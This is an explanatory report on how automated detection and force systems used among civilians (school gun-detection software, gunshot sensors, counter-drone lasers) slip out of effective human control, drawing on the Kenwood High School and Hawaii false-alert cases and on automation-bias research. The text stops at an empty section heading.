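# Loss of human control over automated weapons and surveillance systems in civilian emergencies

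## What loss of human control means and where these systems are used

Police forces, schools, border agencies and armed forces use automated systems to look for threats among civilians. Some only raise an alert, like the software that searches school camera footage for guns. Others apply force, like the lasers that US agencies now fire at drones along the Mexican border. Loss of human control means that no person with authority can direct, correct or stop what a system does in time to affect the outcome. This can happen even with simple technology, and while people are still at their screens.

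### Basic terms

An automated system is a machine that carries out a task by set or learned rules without step-by-step human direction. The school camera software is an example, since nobody tells it which frame to examine next. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, are autonomous. They circle until they pick up the signal of a particular type of radar, then fly at it and explode. Whoever launched the weapon does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby. A remotely operated armed drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it steers itself, because a person still chooses the target.

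A weapon does not have to be sophisticated to count as autonomous. Existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rule-based software, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC cites an incomplete count by a Stockholm peace research institute, which found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

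Systems also differ in how much control a person has over them. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. Some countries have border sentry guns that pick out human targets by themselves but need a person's authorisation to fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode, for example, shoots at incoming rockets while an operator supervises. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or can stop it. The plainest example is an anti-personnel mine, which explodes under whoever steps on it.

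These labels describe only the formal arrangement. The ICRC argues that a person on the loop needs a continuous picture of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so, such as a radio link or a physical switch, to have any effect. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could switch the systems off.

### What it is to be in control

Most writing about AI and loss of control concerns future machines escaping their makers' constraints. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that this literature seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wants an office at 20°C is in control if the thermostat and heater can hold it there, even during a blizzard.

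On their account, control has four requirements. A person or organisation must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. It needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever happens around it, which they call "requisite variety", a term from 1950s cybernetics. Finally, the parts of the organisation must pursue compatible goals.

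In an emergency, whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A delivery company can lose control of one truck and still deliver its parcels, while the truck's driver has lost all control of it. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. A faulty sensor is enough to cause this, even when the AI is far short of superintelligence.

The definition is too broad to use alone where force is involved. Suppose a fully automated gun reliably shot only real attackers. Its owner would be setting and achieving a goal, and so would count as in control, even though nobody could stop the gun from firing. Chin and colleagues openly accept such results, since their framework does not require people to have direct control over AI systems. But a person standing in front of the gun has reason to want somebody to have the authority and time to stop it. The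 narrower definition at the start of this section includes that requirement.

### Three forms of lost control

Loss of control in this narrower sense takes three forms, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

One is uncommanded action, in which the system does something that no person ordered and no person can stop in time. The mine and air-defence accidents are examples, but none of the civilian cases described below is.

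Another form of lost control is empty approval, in which a person signs off on the machine's output without being able to judge it because they lack the time, information or training. Chin and colleagues describe how oversight predictably fails when a process is too complex for the person overseeing it. A possible civilian case is the lockdown of a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. As Jacobs reported in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, software from the company ZeroEyes mistook the clarinet for a gun, and the company's analysts, whose job is to confirm each detection, let the alert through. This was empty approval if the image was too poor for the analysts to judge, but if it was clear enough, they still had control and made an ordinary mistake.

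The remaining form is divided command, in which several authorities act within their own powers without having agreed who decides. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a laser against what it believed were foreign drones near El Paso, Texas. It had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for civilian air traffic, according to an Associated Press source in The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology*. The FAA ordered all aircraft in the area grounded for ten days, but lifted the order after a few hours. Sources in CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* said the laser hit at least one party balloon, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it hit nothing.

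Two weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times story, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone about 50 miles away. The drone belonged to CBP. There is no sign that the laser chose its own target in either case. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, denied that poor communication had caused the El Paso closure, but the military and CBP plainly lacked shared information about who was flying what, since one shot down the other's drone. In March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*).

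### From sensor to reaction

An incident of this sort can pass through six steps. A sensor records something, and software classifies the recording as a threat or as harmless. An alert goes out, and a person checks it. A person or a machine then uses force. Finally, bystanders, other agencies, other machines and sometimes another state react.

A case at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how divided command can defeat a human check even within one school. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, described the findings of the state's inspector general for education. In October 2025 a camera filmed a student holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, the district's detection software, classified the position and angle of his hand as a possible gun and alerted fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police. Trained safety staff checked the image and cancelled the alert.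 The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, and police came and drew their guns on the student. The software only issued the alert. The staff responsible for checking it made the right decision, but the principal could also call in the police and did so without knowing what they had decided.

An autonomous weapon runs through the same sequence without the human check. The ICRC calls this closed loop "sense-think-act". The last link, reaction, can make a small failure large. Chin and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a surveillance system on a tense border develops too high an error rate, the government replaces it with battle-ready troops while engineers repair it, and the neighbouring state reads the troops as preparation for an attack. A modest, repairable fault could then lead to war. No such war is on record, so the example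 shows only that the mechanism is coherent. The FAA's closure of a city's airspace is a real, though much milder, case of a reaction that went beyond the event that set it off.

### What is in civilian use in 2026

Most systems now used among civilians dispatch armed people or help them choose whom to stop, but cannot apply force themselves.

| System | What it does | Can it apply force? | Who gives the order |
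| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gun detection on school cameras | Searches video for visible firearms | No | Police, after school or company staff pass on an alert |
| Gunshot sensors | Locate bangs that may be gunfire | No | Police who respond to the alert |
| Licence-plate readers | Read number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles | No | The officer who stops the car |
| Face recognition | Compares faces with stored pictures | No | The officer who makes the arrest |
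| Drones sent to emergency calls | Send live video ahead of the officers | No, in the usual camera-only form | Police at the scene |
| Counter-drone lasers | Track a drone and burn it | Yes, against objects | The military or border agency operating the laser |
| Armed robots | Carry a gun or an explosive charge | Yes, against people | A remote operator under a commander |

Gun detection software has spread quickly in schools. Hundreds of school buildings probably use some form of it, but there is next to no empirical evidence that it has prevented a shooting, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit reported in *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students* that ZeroEyes alone has school district customers in 46 states. The software can only detect guns that are visible on camera. In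 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a 16-year-old, wounded another student and then shot himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun detection software, but the pistol never came into view of a camera that the software was monitoring.

Harmless alerts far outnumber real ones. Baltimore County runs Omnilert on 9,500 cameras, and fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, according to inspector general figures reported by The Banner. KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security* cites a ZeroEyes executive who said the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts in the year to date, and that more than 160 (about 4%) had led police to apprehend someone, though not necessarily to arrest them. The two figures are not comparable because ZeroEyes' own staff review detections before notifying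 schools and police, while in Baltimore County school staff review the alerts. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reports that in November 2026 a school stopped using a different product that kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

Gunshot sensors are older and better documented. ShotSpotter leads the market, and its maker, SoundThinking (2026), says hundreds of public safety agencies use it. Microphones pick up a loud bang and record its time and place, company reviewers decide whether it was gunfire, and the alert goes to the emergency call centre or to patrol officers. Denver police figures in CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026) cover 25,217 alerts from 2020 to June 2026. Officers found shell casings after 6,672 of them, about a quarter, and made 655 arrests. An alert without casings may still have been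 a real shot, so these figures do not give an error rate, but they do mean that officers mostly arrived expecting gunfire and found no casings. Denver is phasing the system out by the end of 2026. Phoenix has just renewed its $6 million contract despite limited data on whether the technology works, as Buchanan (2026) reported in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*.

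Face recognition has led to documented wrongful arrests, which Chin and colleagues class as failures of sensing, and some authorities have halted its use. Licence-plate readers are starting to merge with drones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says that reading plates from drone video takes very little extra software and that Flock Safety has already turned its drones into flying plate readers.

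More than 1,000 US public safety agencies obtained federal waivers to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight between April 2025 and February 2026, compared with 976 in the previous seven years, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026), which drew on records published by EFF. Having a waiver doesn't mean an agency has a working programme. CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates criminal-justice technology, estimates that some 1,700 agencies use drones but only several dozen have a programme for sending them to emergency calls. Sources differ on how automated the flights are. EFF describes a shift to autonomous flight from rooftop launchpads, with one operator handling several aircraft, while CJTTEC describes a typical response as remotely piloted. Both can be true of different cities. Either way, the automation concerns flying, and officers still decide whether to use force.

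Counter-drone lasers are the clearest case of an automated system that applies force in civilian surroundings. After the February mishaps, a military task force disabled three drones over the Rio Grande Valley in late August, as Corpi (2026) reported in *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*. By early September it had disabled 11 in under two weeks. *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (CBS News) cites military officials as saying that drone activity fell by three quarters over the same period. This suggests the lasers had an effect, but the figure comes from their operators and covers a very short time. Armed police robots remain rare. In the best-known case, in Dallas in 2016, officers remotely drove a machine carrying an explosive charge and chose to detonate it.

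### How a civilian emergency differs from a battlefield

Armed forces have mostly kept autonomous weapons away from places like schools and city streets. The weapons the ICRC surveyed in 2019 attacked objects and vehicles, not people. They were used at sea or around military bases, where there were few civilians. They mostly stayed in one place and ran in autonomous mode for limited periods. Those limits are much of the reason such weapons are predictable. The ICRC's general rule is that the more complex the surroundings and the task, the less autonomy is tolerable, especially where a failure could kill.

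A school corridor fails that test because nearly everyone in it is a student or teacher, and nearly every object they carry is harmless. The base rate, or the share of real threats among everything the system examines, is close to zero, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people.

The rules on force also differ between war and policing. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight, provided they distinguish them from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Police have no such enemy, and international policing standards permit them to use lethal force intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. An officer must therefore judge what a person is doing at that moment. Classifying an object as a gun does not settle this, because the object may be a toy, and even if the gun is real, the person may be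 putting it down.

Authority is also more scattered than in an army, which has one chain of command, at least in principle. A school alert can involve a software company, a district security office, a principal and a police force, and a drone near an airport can involve the military, the border agency and the aviation regulator. Glen VanHerck, a retired general who led US Northern Command, told CBS News that the government still needs a policy for who defends which site with which weapon. In December 2025 Congress allowed more law enforcement bodies to take down drones, provided they have proper training. The Independent noted that this change could make incidents like the one in El Paso more likely.

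## How a false alert becomes an armed response

A false alert does little harm if someone spots the mistake and everyone who received the alert stands down. At Kenwood High School, the safety staff spotted the mistake within two minutes, but armed police still came. Similarly, in January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent out a false statewide warning of an incoming missile, realised its error almost at once, and took 38 minutes to correct it. False alerts are bound to happen when real threats are rare, so the harm they do depends largely on whether people can retract them.

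### Why most alerts are false

How far to trust a gun alert depends on three numbers. One is the base rate, *b*, which here means the share of sightings of people in which a gun is visible. Another is the sensitivity, *s*, the share of those guns that the software detects. The last is the false-positive rate, *f*, the share of harmless sightings that set off an alert. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

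P(gun, given an alert) = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose, hypothetically, that a gun is visible in one of every million camera sightings of people, and that the software detects 95% of guns and raises a false alert on one in 100,000 harmless sightings. A million sightings would then produce an average of 0.95 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 9% of alerts would be real. If guns were a thousand times more common, 99% of the same software's alerts would be real. The Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had the same problem, because there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft in the sky.

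Adding a reviewer who rejects 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones leaves about 0.9 true alerts and 0.5 false ones per million sightings, so about 64% of the remaining alerts are real. A second reviewer of the same quality would raise the share to 97%. But each reviewer also rejects some true alerts. The software alone misses 5% of visible guns, and the share missed rises to about 10% with one reviewer and about 14% with two.

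This calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers and software make unrelated mistakes. A blurred object that the software mistakes for a gun may well look like one to a person too, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes the reviewer even more likely to agree. If the reviewer rejects only half of the false alerts, the share of real ones rises from 9% to just 15%.

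The calculation also leaves out guns that no camera captures clearly, like the one at Antioch High School, and human review can't help with these if they don't trigger an alert.

If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, sending armed police makes sense when *p* times the harm they would prevent exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false response. When *p* is 9%, the harm prevented has to be more than ten times as great. A school shooting is so much worse than a frightening search that even a weak alert might pass this test, but the harm of a false response also includes the risk that officers who arrive with guns drawn will kill someone. The realistic alternative to sending them immediately is to have someone look at the picture first, which took two minutes at Kenwood.

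### What official figures show

Official figures on other detection systems vary widely, partly because each counts something different.

Face recognition can be very accurate under the right conditions. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras on busy streets to compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false, so more than 99% were correct. About one face in 1,500 produced a correct match, a far higher base rate than for guns in schools, and only about one in 300,000 produced a false alert. These are the force's own figures, and they don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black, though ten cases are too few to establish a pattern.

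In the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, an independent test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (Mansfield, 2023), volunteers on a watchlist walked past the Met's cameras among ordinary crowds. At one common setting, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers. It wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist held 1,000 faces, and about one in 6,000 when it held 10,000. A police force can therefore make false alerts ten times as common just by lengthening its watchlist, because each added face is another that a passer-by might resemble.

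Gunshot sensors look much worse, although their errors are harder to count. New York City's comptroller audited the police department's ShotSpotter contract in 2024, using police records from a sample of months in 2022 and 2023. Officers confirmed shootings after 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month. In June 2023, they responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings (13%). They judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not confirm or rule out a shooting for the other 771.

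Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) found a similar share in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*. It examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that the company had classed as probable gunfire. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or about 9%. Some of the unconfirmed alerts in New York and Chicago may have been real shots that left no trace, so neither city's audit gives a true error rate. The Chicago inspectors also found that some officers had cited an area's frequent alerts, including unconfirmed ones, as part of their reason for stopping somebody nearby.

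Official audits of licence-plate readers provide more information about how many scanned vehicles are wanted than about how often the cameras make mistakes. The California State Auditor (2020), in *Automated License Plate Readers*, found that 99.9% of the 320 million plate images held by the Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a wanted list when the camera recorded them. The audit was mainly about privacy and did not measure how often the cameras misread a plate. Most misreadings are harmless because the wrong number is not on the list either, but they are dangerous when the wrong number happens to match a wanted vehicle.

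The federal appeals court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) describes how a false alert led to an armed stop of Denise Green in San Francisco in March 2009. A license plate reader on a patrol car mistook a 3 on her plate for a 7, which produced the number of a stolen vehicle. It was late at night, the reader's photograph was blurred, and the officers in the patrol car could not make out the plate themselves. They radioed in the reader's number, and the dispatcher confirmed that it belonged to a stolen GMC truck, though Green was driving a Lexus. A sergeant further along the road stopped her without checking the whole plate, and several officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before anyone noticed the mistake.

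The dispatcher confirmed only that the misread number was on the list, though this may have sounded like an independent check. Nobody had compared that number with the number on the car. The officers who received the alert could leave that comparison to whoever made the stop, and the sergeant who did so could assume that the officers had already made it. The court ruled that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful, and the city later settled.

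### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

At Kenwood, somebody did check the alert correctly. Taki Allen, then 16, was outside the school with three friends on a Monday evening, waiting for a lift home after football practice, when Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand. The company's monitoring staff saw the image first and forwarded it because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesman said in The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

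The main source for what happened next is Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued jointly with the county police and a county councilman:

- 7:04 pm: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 pm: The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police officer who liaises with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
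- 7:17 pm: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct.
- 7:23 pm: The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The four students sued the company, the county, the school board and several officials in November 2026. No court has yet tested their complaint. It alleges that the principal took a screenshot from the original alert and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police, and that a dispatcher sent officers at 7:21 pm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. At least six police cars came. Officers ordered the students to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them, but found only the bag of crisps.

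The district's timeline, the inspector general's findings and the complaint all put the safety department's cancellation of the alert before officers confirmed there was no weapon. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reverses that order, which would mean the police answered a live alert. But the district had no obvious motive to invent a version in which it had known for 17 minutes that there was no gun.

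By 7:23, officers were responding to a report of an armed suspect. The software's alert was 19 minutes old and three people had rejected it, but a principal and a police officer had then passed it on, which probably made it more believable. The students' lawyer says the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Some of them knew, at least by the end, that the report had come from AI software. One told the students that "AI is not the best", and another swore about "Omnilerts", according to the complaint as described in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. As the officers left, one thanked the students for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem".

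### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported the findings of its investigation in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text message. The investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen could cause a user to overlook the cancellation, The Banner reported. The principal told investigators of noticing it only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the grounds.

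The principal had no formal role in judging the alert. Under the district's procedure, only the safety department validates or cancels alerts and calls the police. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", as Baltimore County Public Schools put it. But anyone who receives a picture of an apparent gunman can call the police, and many people would feel obliged to.

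Sending an alert to more people therefore makes it harder to cancel. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is 14% with three recipients and 54% with fifteen, the number at Kenwood. The 5% is invented, and most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police. But each additional recipient increases the risk, even if that person has no decision to make.

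The district was unsure what administrators were supposed to do. Its spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by going to the school's police officer. Later that week she clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff, according to The Banner. Administrators had supposedly been trained in person before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs.

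The students' lawyer says the principal's call overrode the cancellation, and has questioned whether she had the authority to do that. The inspector general's account suggests she did not override it knowingly, because she hadn't seen it. Either way, the procedure did not stop a cancelled alert from going to the police as a live threat.

The inspector general also found that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved, which could create dangerous situations, WMAR-2 News reported. This is loss of control in the sense used here, but a limited form, because the officers remained in command of their weapons throughout. The safety staff had the authority to end the incident and believed they had done so. They could not correct what the officers were doing because they did not know officers had been sent.

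The inspector general recommended that the safety department review how many people receive alerts, that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that school executives and the police train on the procedure twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that month.

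Allen's family suspected racial bias, since he and his friends are Black. The inspector general found none, noting that the software analyses objects and does not use race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because software that does not use race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, for example if the contrast between an object and a darker hand makes the object harder to identify. Settling the matter would require error counts for different groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software could answer.

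### The search at Parkville

On the evening of Friday, 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved students to a supervised area while officers searched the school, found no weapon and gave the all-clear, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*.

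Nobody reported officers pointing guns at students at Parkville, but the incident may reveal a more basic weakness than Kenwood does. If staff followed the procedure, the safety department had validated the alert before the police came. In that case the reviewers made a mistake, and better handling of cancellations would not have helped because there was nothing to cancel. The search may still have been the right decision. Calling the police to look for a possible gun is reasonable when a reviewer can't tell what an image shows, and moving students out of the way first is cautious.

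### Did the system work as intended?

After Kenwood, both Omnilert and the district said that the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert said that the software detected a possible threat and sent it for human review, and that the company's involvement ended once the event was marked as resolved. Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, said that the program was supposed to raise an alert so that people could take a look, and that it had done so.

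This has some merit, because the software is meant to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the judgement to people, and the district's reviewers judged the image correctly within two minutes. The image may also have been ambiguous. The inspector general described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond Allen's fingers, at about hip or pocket level. Omnilert's spokesman said that the image looked like a gun even to most people who knew it wasn't one. Allen said that the image the police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

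But the claim holds only if "the system" ends where Omnilert's part ends. The company's own reviewers, who judged the image to be a probable gun, are part of the product. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the district pays $560,000 a year for their monitoring service. The notifications are also part of the product, and the inspector general found that their design could lead people to miss a cancellation. The whole arrangement, from camera to police, is meant to send armed officers to real guns and not to children with snacks, and it failed to do that.

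The company seems to have changed its position. In October 2025 it said the process had functioned as intended, but after the students sued, it told WMAR-2 News that the incident "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This is a better standard, which the arrangement at Kenwood did not meet.

According to the complaint, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. In a school, that can't mean a 90% chance that the student had a gun, although anyone reading it on a phone could easily take it that way. Suppose the developers had tested the software on a set of images, half of which showed guns, and nine in ten images with this rating showed one. The rating would then multiply the odds of a gun by nine, raising them from one in a million to about nine in a million. These figures are again illustrative, and nobody has published how Omnilert calculates its rating.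 But a score based on test images is a poor guide to the chance of a gun in a school corridor unless somebody adjusts it for how rare guns are there.

Critics have made a similar mistake in the other direction. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required a call to the police, and the students' complaint and The New Republic both took this to mean that 99% of alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a police officer's holstered pistol would also be correct without requiring a call. And a call to the police does not always mean that there was a gun, as Parkville shows.

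Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the rest needed the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a justified call. The 1% figure measures workload. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate, which depends on how many harmless sightings the cameras recorded without raising an alert, and it leaves out any guns the software missed.

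The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. With the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that is about one per camera every two years. This is a low rate for a single camera, but safety staff still have to judge about a dozen alerts a day, nearly all of them for harmless objects.

The case for keeping such systems, with human review, is that a reviewer can dismiss a false alert in a minute or two, while nobody can review a gun that the software ignored. Omnilert argues that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, so the software should flag anything that could be one and leave people to check the alerts. If reviewers are quick and accurate, as they were at Kenwood, and the police hear only about the alerts that reviewers validate, even a very high rate of false alerts takes up little more than staff time.

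The benefits are much less certain. Julian Jones, the county councilman who had demanded a review of the system, said officials showed him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement describes none of them. There is still almost no evidence that gun detection software has prevented a school shooting. Human review limits the harm from false alerts only if its result is final. At Kenwood, the district paid for two rounds of human review, but an armed response still followed, based on a picture that the second round had rejected.

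### Hawaii and the problem of recalling an alert

Hawaii's false missile alert is the best-documented case of officials trying to withdraw a warning. No detection software was involved, and no sensor had picked up anything. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees emergency alert rules, investigated and published its findings in April 2018 as *Report and Recommendations*.

Just after 8 am on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The supervisor phoned the officers on duty, pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recorded message. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which was not in the script. The incoming supervisor knew that a drill was planned, but thought it was for the outgoing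 shift, and so was not there to oversee it.

One officer later said in a written statement that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and had believed that the attack was real. The officer chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test version. The software showed the same confirmation prompt that it used for tests. The officer clicked yes, and no second person had to approve the alert. At 8:07, phones, televisions and radios across the state carried a warning that a ballistic missile was inbound and that people should seek immediate shelter.

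The confirmation prompt can catch an accidental click, but it won't stop an officer who mistakenly believes missiles are on their way, because that officer intends to send the alert.

The agency knew of its mistake within minutes, and by 8:10 it had confirmed with Pacific Command that there was no missile. At 8:12 it issued a cancellation. This stopped the alert from going to more devices but did not notify the people who had already received it, and their phones still showed the warning. At 8:20 the agency posted a correction on social media. Many people tried to phone the agency and could not get through.

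A proper correction had to go out through the same channels as the alert. The agency had a ready-made message for a missile attack, which took only a menu choice and a click to send, but it had no message for a false alarm and no procedure for sending one. Staff had to work out which type of emergency message they could use, consult the federal emergency agency about it and write the text. The correction went out at 8:45.

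In both incidents, the cancellation worked technically but did not change what people believed. At Kenwood, it closed the alert in Omnilert's system, but the principal still acted on the original picture. In Hawaii, it stopped the broadcast, but people kept looking for shelter. Unlike Hawaii's system, Omnilert automatically sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert. By then, however, people were also passing the alert on by phone and forwarded screenshot. The precinct and the responding officers heard about it that way, so the cancellation sent to the original fifteen recipients did not reach them.

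Hawaii's agency afterwards required two people to approve an alert and wrote a false-alarm message in advance. For schools, the most specific proposals come from the students' lawyers, so they are part of a campaign as well as a lawsuit. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also proposes that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert, and that nobody be able to override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree.

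These proposals address the failure at Kenwood more directly than the inspector general's do. Training and a better app make it less likely that a principal will miss a cancellation, but they still depend on every recipient noticing it. A check by the dispatcher would work even if a recipient missed the cancellation. At Kenwood, the cancellation was 15 minutes old when the dispatcher sent the officers. But the dispatcher would need to know that the report of an armed person came from an Omnilert alert, and a worried caller may not think to mention it.

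## Why human supervisors miss machine errors

A human check protects people only if the reviewer notices the machine's mistakes. The reviewers at Kenwood caught the error within two minutes, but many others miss such errors. People tend to accept a machine's output, their attention fades when little happens, they lose skills they no longer use, and sometimes they have no time to think. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with students and volunteers, so it is a better guide to how supervisors miss errors than to how often police officers or soldiers miss them.

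### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People act on wrong alerts (errors of commission), and they miss things because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission).

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to landmarks on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

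In *Automation*, an account of the research for NASA, Skitka reported that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

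On average the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind trust in it does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

The aided students still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided students. They got about 11 more events right when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed. The aid is worth using if every event matters equally, but it may not be if the errors it causes lead to someone being shot.

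In a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

Adding a second reviewer may not help much either. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. The second student was also doing arithmetic problems, so the experiment didn't test two people giving an alert their full attention.

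High stakes do not reliably make people more sceptical of a machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, who played the part of a drone operator. Each participant briefly saw eight pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory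 and from 65% to 41% online.

The participants could not look at the symbol again, so they could check the robot only against their memory. Nobody told them how accurate the robot was. Deferring to a more capable partner is sensible, but the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves without evidence that it was. A police officer who receives an alert from an unfamiliar system has similarly little basis for judging whether it is correct.

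Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds they then received advice that the experimenters attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the rate was highest in the middle group because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

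This curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. Participants had also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been reasonable.

Errors of omission are hardest to avoid where people look only when the software raises an alert, as Baltimore County's school reviewers do.

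### Fading attention

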